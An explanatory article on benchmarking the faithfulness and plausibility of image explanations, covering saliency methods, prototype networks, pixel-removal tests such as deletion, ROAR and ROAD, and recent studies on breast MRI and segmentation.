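# Testing image explanations for faithfulness and plausibility: benchmarks for saliency maps and prototype networks

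## What do faithfulness and plausibility mean for an image explanation?

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a score for each possible label. The network computes those scores from millions of learned numbers, which nobody can directly interpret as reasons. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods to explain the predicted label. Two forms of explanation are common for images. A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each pixel or patch for its importance to the prediction, and viewers usually see it as a coloured overlay. A case-based explanation justifies the prediction by pointing to similar training examples or parts of them. Most saliency methods are post hoc, a term that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses for methods that explain a model after its training. Case-based explanations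 of images come mostly from prototype networks, whose designers build the explanation into the architecture.

A saliency map or a prototype explanation can be wrong about the model it explains, so researchers have developed benchmarks for explanations, much as they have for accuracy. These benchmarks measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility, which is how closely it matches what people expect or find convincing.

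### A coloured patch next to the lesion

A skin-cancer classifier from 2021 shows how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Many photographs in the public ISIC archive of skin lesions include a coloured calibration patch near the edge of the frame. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) collected images from the archive for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Of these, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign lesions had a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. They trained VGG16, a standard network from 2014, on these images and then pasted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions. The share that the classifier flagged as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same area with artificial skin produced no such drop, so the drop was due to the patch itself rather than the loss of the pixels it covered.

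A saliency map for one of those mistaken "benign" predictions is faithful if it highlights the patch, but a dermatologist would find it absurd. A map that highlights the lesion would seem plausible to the dermatologist but would misrepresent how the classifier made its prediction. For a second classifier that does rely on the lesion, the lesion map would be both faithful and plausible, and the patch map would be neither.

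| | Plausible to a dermatologist | Implausible to a dermatologist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | Highlight on the lesion, for a classifier that relies on the lesion | Highlight on the patch, for a classifier that relies on the patch |
| Unfaithful | Highlight on the lesion, for a classifier that relies on the patch | Highlight on an irrelevant stretch of bare skin, for either classifier |

A viewer cannot tell from the map alone whether the model and the explanation are sound. According to *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), a sensible-looking map may mean that both are sound or that both have failed. A strange-looking map may mean that the model is flawed and the explanation is faithful, or that the model is sound and the explanation is unfaithful.

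The real classifier was also less clear-cut than the table. When Nauta, Walsh and colleagues painted over the patches in benign test images, the predicted probability moved towards "malignant" for 99.7% of them, but only 21.1% crossed the decision threshold. For most of these images the network also used other evidence, so a faithful map would have to give some weight to both. Faithfulness and plausibility are both matters of degree, and plausibility also depends on the viewer. An engineer who already suspects that the network relies on the patch would find a highlight on it convincing.

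### The two definitions and the Co-12 properties

The usual reference for the distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper about language models. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst case. They give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and assumes its explanation gives the actual reasons for the prediction.

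They also separate faithfulness from usefulness, using a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they could spot errors from the silly-looking highlights. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

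Terminology varies between papers. Some write "fidelity", "correctness" or "descriptive accuracy" for faithfulness, and "coherence", "alignment" or "persuasiveness" for plausibility. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses "faithful" more strictly, for methods that satisfy every item on a list of mathematical axioms. One axiom requires a score of zero for any pixel that has no effect on the prediction, and another requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued against such all-or-nothing standards. An explanation simplifies the model, so somebody will always find an input on which the two diverge, and collecting such counterexamples does not help anyone choose a method. A graded sense of faithfulness seems more useful for benchmarks, because they return scores.

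*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) places faithfulness and plausibility in a wider scheme of twelve properties, the Co-12.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
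| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | How well it separates one outcome from another |
| | Covariate complexity | How understandable its features are |
| Presentation | Compactness | How large it is |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| | Confidence | Whether it carries information about certainty, and how accurate that is |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
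| | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs |
| | Controllability | Whether the user can influence it |

In this scheme, correctness is faithfulness and coherence is plausibility. The other ten properties matter because a benchmark labelled as a faithfulness test can easily measure one of them instead. For example, a map that stays the same when the image changes slightly scores well on continuity but may still be unfaithful to the model.

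The scheme comes from a survey of conference papers from 2014 to 2020. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, one in three supported it only with anecdotal examples, and one in five tested it with users. Measurement has since become much more common. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups, but they say the field still lacks agreed standards.

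### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Accuracy benchmarks rely on people labelling pictures, but nobody can label explanations for faithfulness in the same way. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations. Annotations of what the model should have used can't replace faithfulness labels because they record human expectations, so using them shifts the test towards plausibility.

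Explaining VGG16's output is hard even though an engineer can print every weight and intermediate value. Every pixel enters the calculation, and a saliency map has to reduce that calculation to one number per pixel. Several reasonable ways of doing this produce different maps.

Even when a classifier's complete rule is known, there may not be a single correct saliency map. A toy version of the skin classifier gives a "benign" score of 1 if the image contains at least one coloured patch and 0 otherwise. If an image has two patches, covering either one alone leaves the score at 1, so by this test neither patch matters. Covering both lowers the score to 0, so together they account for the whole score. A map could also split the credit and give each patch one half.

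Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be indirect. They start from something that ought to hold if an explanation were faithful, and check whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of near-identical cases should then be near-identical.
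- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. A saliency map then amounts to a claim about which parts matter, and a tester can erase them and see whether the prediction changes.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two networks could agree on every input but compute their answers differently, and it is then unclear whether a faithful explanation should describe the shared behaviour or the separate mechanisms. The two-patch example violates the independence assumption. The tests still have value, but a failed test may be evidence against the assumption rather than the explanation.

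### How saliency methods compute a map

Gradient methods measure how much the score of a chosen class would change if a pixel changed slightly. If S(x) is the class score for image x, the simplest version displays the size of ∂S/∂xᵢ at each pixel i. This gradient can be close to zero even in a coloured patch that determined the outcome, because once the evidence from the patch has saturated the score, making the patch slightly bluer barely changes the score.

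Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses this by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and adding up gradients as the real image gradually fades in:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The pixel values sum to S(x) − S(x′), so the map accounts for the whole difference in score. The map also depends on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a value of zero, however much it mattered to the score.

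Grad-CAM uses values from further inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into a series of feature maps, which are grids with a list of feature values at each location. The last grid is often only 7 × 7. Grad-CAM weights each feature by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted features at each location, and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which produces a smooth, coarse map.

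Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records the drop in score at each position. RISE applies many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the score high. LIME divides the image into regions, switches random subsets of them off, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A region's Shapley value is the change in score when that region is added to the image, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added. In the two-patch example, occlusion with a patch-sized square gives each patch a value of zero, and Shapley values give each patch a value of one half. Wolf and colleagues favour Shapley values because they satisfy every axiom on their list. The exact calculation grows exponentially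 with the number of pixels or regions, so in practice everyone approximates it.

Attention-based maps apply to transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, updates each patch's features with a mix of features from all patches, weighted by what are called attention weights. Some maps plot the weights from one layer, while others combine them across layers to estimate how much each patch contributed overall. Attention weights are appealing as explanations because they are part of the computation, but they don't show how the network transforms the features they mix. Jacovi and Goldberg cite attention as a mechanism that researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on it.

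These families differ in whether the map depends on the class. Gradients, Grad-CAM and perturbation methods all start from the score of one class, so their maps are class-specific. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, a user can request one map for "dog" and another for "cat". Raw attention weights are the same for every class, so the resulting map is class-agnostic. It may correctly show where information flowed without explaining why the network answered "dog", which is the question that contrastivity covers in the Co-12 scheme. Some attention-based methods add gradients of a class score to make their maps class-specific.

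### How ProtoPNet computes and displays an explanation

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the prototype network that most later designs modify. Each prototype is a learned feature vector that represents part of an image. During training, each prototype is replaced with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real image. The network for classifying 200 bird species had ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

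1. A convolutional network turns a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 feature map. Each of the 49 locations holds a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, the same length as a prototype.
2. The network compares each prototype p with each location. It takes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it to a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small constant. A perfect match gives a high value, and a distant vector gives a value near zero. The 49 results form the prototype's similarity map.
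3. The network keeps only the maximum of each map. This one number represents how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the image.
4. A final layer multiplies the maxima by class weights and adds them up into a score for each class. Before the last stage of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, and that last stage pushes the negative weights towards zero.
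5. For display, the software enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image and overlays it as a heat map.
6. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map. This is the activation box, and the viewer sees it beside the matching training patch.

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype from that species' head. The network multiplies this by a weight of 1.180, which adds 7.669 points to the species' score. A wing prototype adds 4.950. The total, which anyone can check by adding up the prototypes' contributions, is 32.736, compared with 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

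This arithmetic is the basis for calling such networks interpretable by design. The case is good as far as it goes, because the similarity scores do produce the prediction. Chen and colleagues contrast this with post hoc methods, whose explanations play no part in the classification. But the viewer also sees a box on a bird's head and takes it to mean that the head produced the score, which steps 1 to 4 do not establish. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim that needs testing, with the same tests as for any post hoc method.

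A prototype explanation is faithful if its scores drive the prediction and the pixels in the box drive those scores. The architecture guarantees only the first condition. The explanation is plausible if a person agrees that the two patches look alike and that the part is a sensible one to compare.

### From the feature map back to the image

Chen and colleagues write that the similarity map "preserves the spatial relation of the convolutional output", which is true of the 7 × 7 grid. Enlarging the grid to cover the photograph requires assuming that a location in the feature map corresponds to the same location in the image. Grad-CAM relies on the same assumption.

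On this assumption, each of the 49 locations stands for a tile of 32 × 32 pixels. But a location's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is far larger than that. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows how to calculate its size. A layer with a k × k kernel widens the field by k − 1 steps of the grid it operates on, and each step covers more pixels as the network shrinks its feature maps. In the last block of VGG-16, the network used in the skin-cancer study, one step spans 16 pixels, so the three 3 × 3 convolutions add 96 pixels. The whole network's receptive field is 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel image. For ResNet-152 it is 1,507 pixels. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on both networks. Some later prototype networks use vision transformers, in which every patch can influence every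 other from the first layer.

The box does not show this. Its threshold is a percentile, so roughly the top 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels pass it in every image, and even a prototype that matches nothing in the picture gets a box. If those pixels lie together, they fill a square about 50 pixels wide.

Wolf and colleagues prove with a small example that the location assumption can fail completely. They pass a 3 × 3 image that is zero everywhere except its top-left pixel through two convolutional layers. Each layer's kernel has a single non-zero weight, in its top-left corner, which moves the signal down and to the right. The output is a 2 × 2 grid in which only the bottom-right location is active. Enlarging this grid the way ProtoPNet does produces a map that highlights the bottom-right of the image, although only the top-left pixel had any influence.

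Nobody would train that network, and the problem is less severe in ordinary ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within the receptive field follows a bell-shaped curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full area. Pixels near the centre usually have the most influence, so enlarged maps often highlight a reasonable region. However, the architecture doesn't limit how much a similarity score can depend on pixels outside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this dependence spatial misalignment, and it has to be measured for each network.

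## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction?

The most common faithfulness test for a saliency map is to remove the highlighted pixels from the image. If those pixels drove the prediction, removing them should lower the model's confidence more than removing others would. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two scores, deletion and insertion, which researchers still use widely. At the time, researchers usually checked a map by comparing it with a box that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network might recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. A map that highlighted the road would then correctly show what the network used but fail the comparison.

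The deletion test works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for the class the model predicted, and rank the pixels or patches from most to least salient.
2. Record the model's confidence in that class on the intact image.
3. Overwrite the next few pixels in the ranking with a replacement value, such as black, and record the confidence again.
4. Repeat until none of the original image is left.
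5. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means confidence dropped sharply early on. Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a large area is good.

For example, suppose an image has four patches, and a saliency map ranks them A, B, C, D. The table gives the model's confidence as a tester removes them in that order and in reverse.

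| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most salient first (A, B, C, D) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Least salient first (D, C, B, A) | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the first area is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30. A map with the opposite ranking would score much worse, at 0.66.

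The second row also gives the insertion result for the original map. Removing D, C and B leaves only A, with a confidence of 0.5. Adding A to an empty canvas produces the same image if the canvas uses the same replacement value. The insertion curve is therefore 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, with an area of 0.66. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked patches are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

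The areas depend on the network's confidence as well as on the map. If a second network had exactly half the first one's confidence at every step, its deletion area would be 0.15, although the map would be no better. The scores are therefore unsuitable for comparing explanations across models. Even for one model, a score is hard to interpret without the score of a random ranking to compare it with.

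In the 2018 experiments on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The comparison somewhat favored RISE, because its random masking is close to what the test does.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that the methods with the best deletion scores may have the worst insertion scores, and vice versa. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this happens because the two tests start from different images. The first steps of deletion stay close to the real image, where a sharp map does well by marking the most important spot. Insertion starts from an artificial canvas, where a spread-out map does well because it restores pixels from many parts of the image. Studies also stop at different points,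 and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists some that use only the top 3.6%, 30% or 50% of pixels.

Despite these problems, the tests remain a standard way to support claims about which parts of an image a model relies on. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses them as evidence that its recogniser relies on the signing hand rather than the background. That inference is sound if confidence falls because the hand is missing, but not if it falls because the picture now has a hole in it.

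### Replacement values and distribution shift

A standard convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a tester has to replace pixels rather than remove them. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value and, for insertion, started from a blurred copy of the image. They didn't start insertion from a constant background because the restored region can create new evidence. An oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, for example, may look like a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings, and they wanted "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This aim seems questionable for a test of explanations, because the replacement value that fools a classifier fastest may do so by adding something strange rather than by removing evidence.

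The main objection to testing explanations by removing pixels is that the model's output on the altered images may be unreliable. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. When the model's confidence drops, a tester cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the lost evidence and how much from this distribution shift.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50 that had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks that they trained from scratch on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held enough information for most of the task, but the original network couldn't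 use it in that form.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues added retraining to the test and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network on the modified training set. The score is this network's accuracy on the modified test set, and lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method. The tester repeats this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets, with five training runs for each setting.

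The results were bad for the simplest methods. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after the removal of the top 90% of pixels.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

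Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. At each pixel, SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values, and VarGrad takes the variance. Removing pixels chosen at random, or by an edge detector with no access to the model, did more damage than removing the pixels highlighted by any of the three basic methods.

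However, the score comes from a retrained network, not the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable, but a map can be faithful even if accuracy doesn't drop.

The skin-cancer classifier from 2021 would be such a case. If a tester erased the coloured calibration patches from the whole dataset, a new network could learn to rely on the lesions instead. Its accuracy might stay high, in which case a correct map of the original network would get a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features a particular model uses.

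Redundant evidence is a related problem because if two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues hoped to detect this by testing at several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

### Holes that give away the class

Retraining creates another difficulty, because the new network can learn from the holes left by the erased pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". If a saliency map correctly highlights the object, erasing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and the retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position. Accuracy then stays high, so the test gives a good map a poor score.

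To see how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, using the masks alone. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. A large part of a ROAR score could therefore reflect the shape of the removed region.

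Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging.

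Rong and colleagues tested whether noisy averaging helped by ranking eight saliency methods twice, once removing the most salient pixels first and once removing the least salient first. When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Among the four methods based on Integrated Gradients, the same one came last in the first ranking and first in the second. With noisy averaging, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings were also similar with and without retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The researchers therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33 and meant that the score again came from the original network.

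A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest some of it may be legitimate, because a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Another drawback of the averaging is that it largely restores removed pixels when they are scattered, because neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, whereas a solid block is much harder to restore.

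### Good scores for maps that ignore the model

ROAR scores depend heavily on whether the erased pixels are scattered or form a solid block. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR with two "explanations" that have nothing to do with any model. One erases random pixels, and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same total area. On a dataset of 200 bird species, with half of each image erased, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% for the random pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, it would rate the rectangle far above the random pixels.

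Real saliency maps benefit from the same effect. In the 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues slightly blurred maps from several methods. A blur uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about it. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although many of the improvements were small. Grad-CAM was an exception, probably because its maps are already coarse. Among the unblurred maps, roughness alone predicted most of the variation in ROAR scores, with R² between 0.82 and 0.95.

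This may explain part of the 2018 ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more spread out.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map's ROAR score can improve even when the map loses all its information about the model. In their example, each image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first pixel. Half of the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second. A faithful map indicates which pixel the model relies on, so for half of the models the tester erases the second pixel, and the label can still be read from the first. A map that always points to the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because erasing that pixel always removes the label. The problem is again that ROAR measures how much the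 remaining data reveal about the label, which depends only indirectly on what the model used.

Poppi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, found an even simpler way to beat a different group of scores. Papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives often multiply the image by the saliency map, so that only the highlighted parts remain visible. Average Drop measures how much confidence the model then loses, Increase in Confidence counts how often its confidence goes up, and Coherency compares the map of the original image with the map of the masked one.

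Poppi and colleagues built a map called Fake-CAM, which gives the same weight to every pixel except one. Multiplying an image by this map leaves the image almost unchanged, so the model's confidence barely changes, and the map computed from the multiplied image is the same as the first. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), Fake-CAM gets nearly perfect results on all three scores without explaining anything.

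Poppi and colleagues proposed fixing this by penalising maps that highlight too much. Their ADCC score is the harmonic mean of three numbers: Coherency, one minus the Average Drop, and one minus the map's complexity, which is essentially the share of the image that it highlights. A harmonic mean is low whenever one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM highlights all but one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so even with perfect values for the other two parts, its ADCC is 3/(1 + 1 + 50,176), or about 0.00006. This rules out Fake-CAM, but it also favours small highlights. If a model uses the whole scene, as a network that recognises beaches might, a faithful map would get a poor ADCC.

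Fake-CAM is less of a problem for deletion curves, which need a ranking of pixels. It gives 50,175 pixels the same top score, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. But *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) says Poppi and colleagues showed that deletion and insertion scores are also easy to inflate.

### Fine-tuning on masked images

A more recent approach adapts the network to missing pixels without using any saliency map. The tester fine-tunes the trained network on images with random parts removed. Because the parts are chosen at random, which parts are missing gives no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method being compared.

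Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the training and test conditions exactly. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch replaced by the mean colour in half of the training images. At test time they delete one patch at a time and record how far the class score falls. The result for an image is the rank correlation between these 16 drops and the total saliency that the map assigns to each patch, where 1 means that both rank the patches in the same order.

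Fine-tuning caused almost no loss of accuracy on intact images, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. When a blank square covered the patch where it did the most damage, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that the original drop occurred partly because the network was unfamiliar with blank squares.

This design avoids several of the earlier problems. The test makes the same 16 deletions for every method, so a blurry map gains nothing from the shape of the deleted regions. The score depends only on rank order, so a less confident network gets no advantage. This let Hesse and colleagues compare different models. They found that networks with built-in explanations had more faithful maps than standard networks. They also found that maps often scored better when they kept the sign of their values. This conflicts with the 2018 ROAR results, in which squaring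 the values, which removes the sign, improved every basic method.

The drawback is that the test is narrower. It can't assess detail within a patch, although Hesse and colleagues obtained similar rankings with 64 patches. Deleting one region at a time, which the synthetic FunnyBirds dataset allows for whole bird parts, also misses redundancy. If either of two calibration patches is enough for a "benign" label, a map gets no credit for highlighting both. The test is also partly circular, because an occlusion map made with the same 16 blank squares would get a perfect score by construction.

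*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) can still remove many pixels at once. It fine-tunes the network on images with up to a fraction β of their pixels removed at random. To test a map, it removes a random sample of the map's top-ranked pixels rather than all of them, and never more than β of the whole image. With β at 0.1, for example, a 224 × 224 image would lose at most 5,017 pixels, and the network has already been fine-tuned on images missing that many.

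They also tested the metrics themselves by replacing increasing amounts of a saliency map with noise, which gave six versions whose correct order they could assume in advance. They then measured the correlation between that order and the order each metric produced. In their set-up, when important pixels are removed, −1 means the metric recovered the order perfectly and +1 means it got the order backwards.

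| Metric (CIFAR-100, ResNet) | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | Grad-CAM maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest near the top. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to class information in the holes left by removed pixels, and possibly to poor convergence in retraining. F-Fidelity was the only metric that got the direction right, though its score of −0.60 over six versions is far from reliable. On a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, it scored a perfect −1.00 for both kinds of map. Most of the benefit for SmoothGrad-Squared came from removing fewer pixels, since random partial removal did just as well without fine-tuning.

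This check is useful but easy. It assumes that the starting map is good and that noise makes it worse. It also compares versions of one map rather than different methods. Telling Grad-CAM from Integrated Gradients could be much harder than telling either from noise.

Fine-tuning also has a milder form of ROAR's problem, because the network being tested differs slightly from the one in use. Similar accuracy before and after fine-tuning is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the network still relies on the same evidence. Training on images with missing patches might even teach it to rely on more of the image. The change is surely smaller than with retraining from scratch, and it is the same for every explanation method.

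### Four replacement strategies in a breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much the replacement value can still matter. The researchers trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", using a public dataset of 1,022 samples, 116 of which they kept for testing. They generated saliency maps with seven methods: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, two methods based on attention weights alone, and three that combine attention with gradients.

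They then ran deletion with four replacement strategies. Three overwrite the selected patches, one with an extreme dark value, one with an extreme bright value and one with the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, works only for transformers. It blocks the selected patches inside the attention computation, so nothing from them reaches the rest of the network and the tester doesn't need a replacement value.

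The table gives deletion scores for a random ranking and four of the methods. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

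Under black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and the random ranking 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. On this test alone, Grad-CAM looks no better than chance, and HiResCAM if anything slightly worse. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The gap widened mainly because the random ranking's score changed, while Grad-CAM's hardly did. Black patches badly disrupted the prediction wherever they were, so it made little difference which ones came first.

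Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. The wider gap fits that view but doesn't prove it, since a biased test can also separate methods. A separate reason to prefer masking is that it leaves the remaining image untouched and adds no artificial intensities.

The top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, tied on deletion under attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). These differences are small for a test set of 116 samples.

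Most comparisons of this kind are unfair to raw attention, because deletion tracks confidence in one class and so favours class-specific maps such as Grad-CAM's. To address this, Poolpol and colleagues made the gradient-based methods class-agnostic by averaging their maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. The two pure attention methods scored 0.407 and 0.413, and the best class-agnostic map, from Grad-SAM, scored 0.403.

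So a good part of Grad-CAM's lead came from using class-specific information. That shouldn't count against it when a user wants to know why the model answered "malignant", because the explanation should be specific to that class. But class-specific information is a confounder when a researcher wants to know whether gradients or attention better track the flow of information. Averaging over classes is only one way to remove this confounder, and may disadvantage some methods more than others.

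The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 0.57 on three classes. The test is still valid, because faithfulness concerns what the model did, whether or not it was right. But Poolpol and colleagues say it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a stronger model, and they tested only one architecture on one task.

### From classification to segmentation

Researchers have begun to apply removal tests to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel rather than the whole image. An explanation then shows which pixels led the network to label a particular region "sheep", for example. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these saliency maps, using two standard datasets, Pascal VOC and SBD, and three pretrained networks. The benchmark measures how the prediction responds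 to interventions on the image, how much saliency falls outside the target region, how stable the maps are under small perturbations, and how long they take to compute.

They report a trade-off between faithfulness and stability across families of methods, which visual inspection had not revealed. They also propose Dual-Evidence Attribution, which combines gradients with the measured effect of altering whole regions. Like RISE in 2018, this method relies on the same kind of evidence that the benchmark uses to score it.

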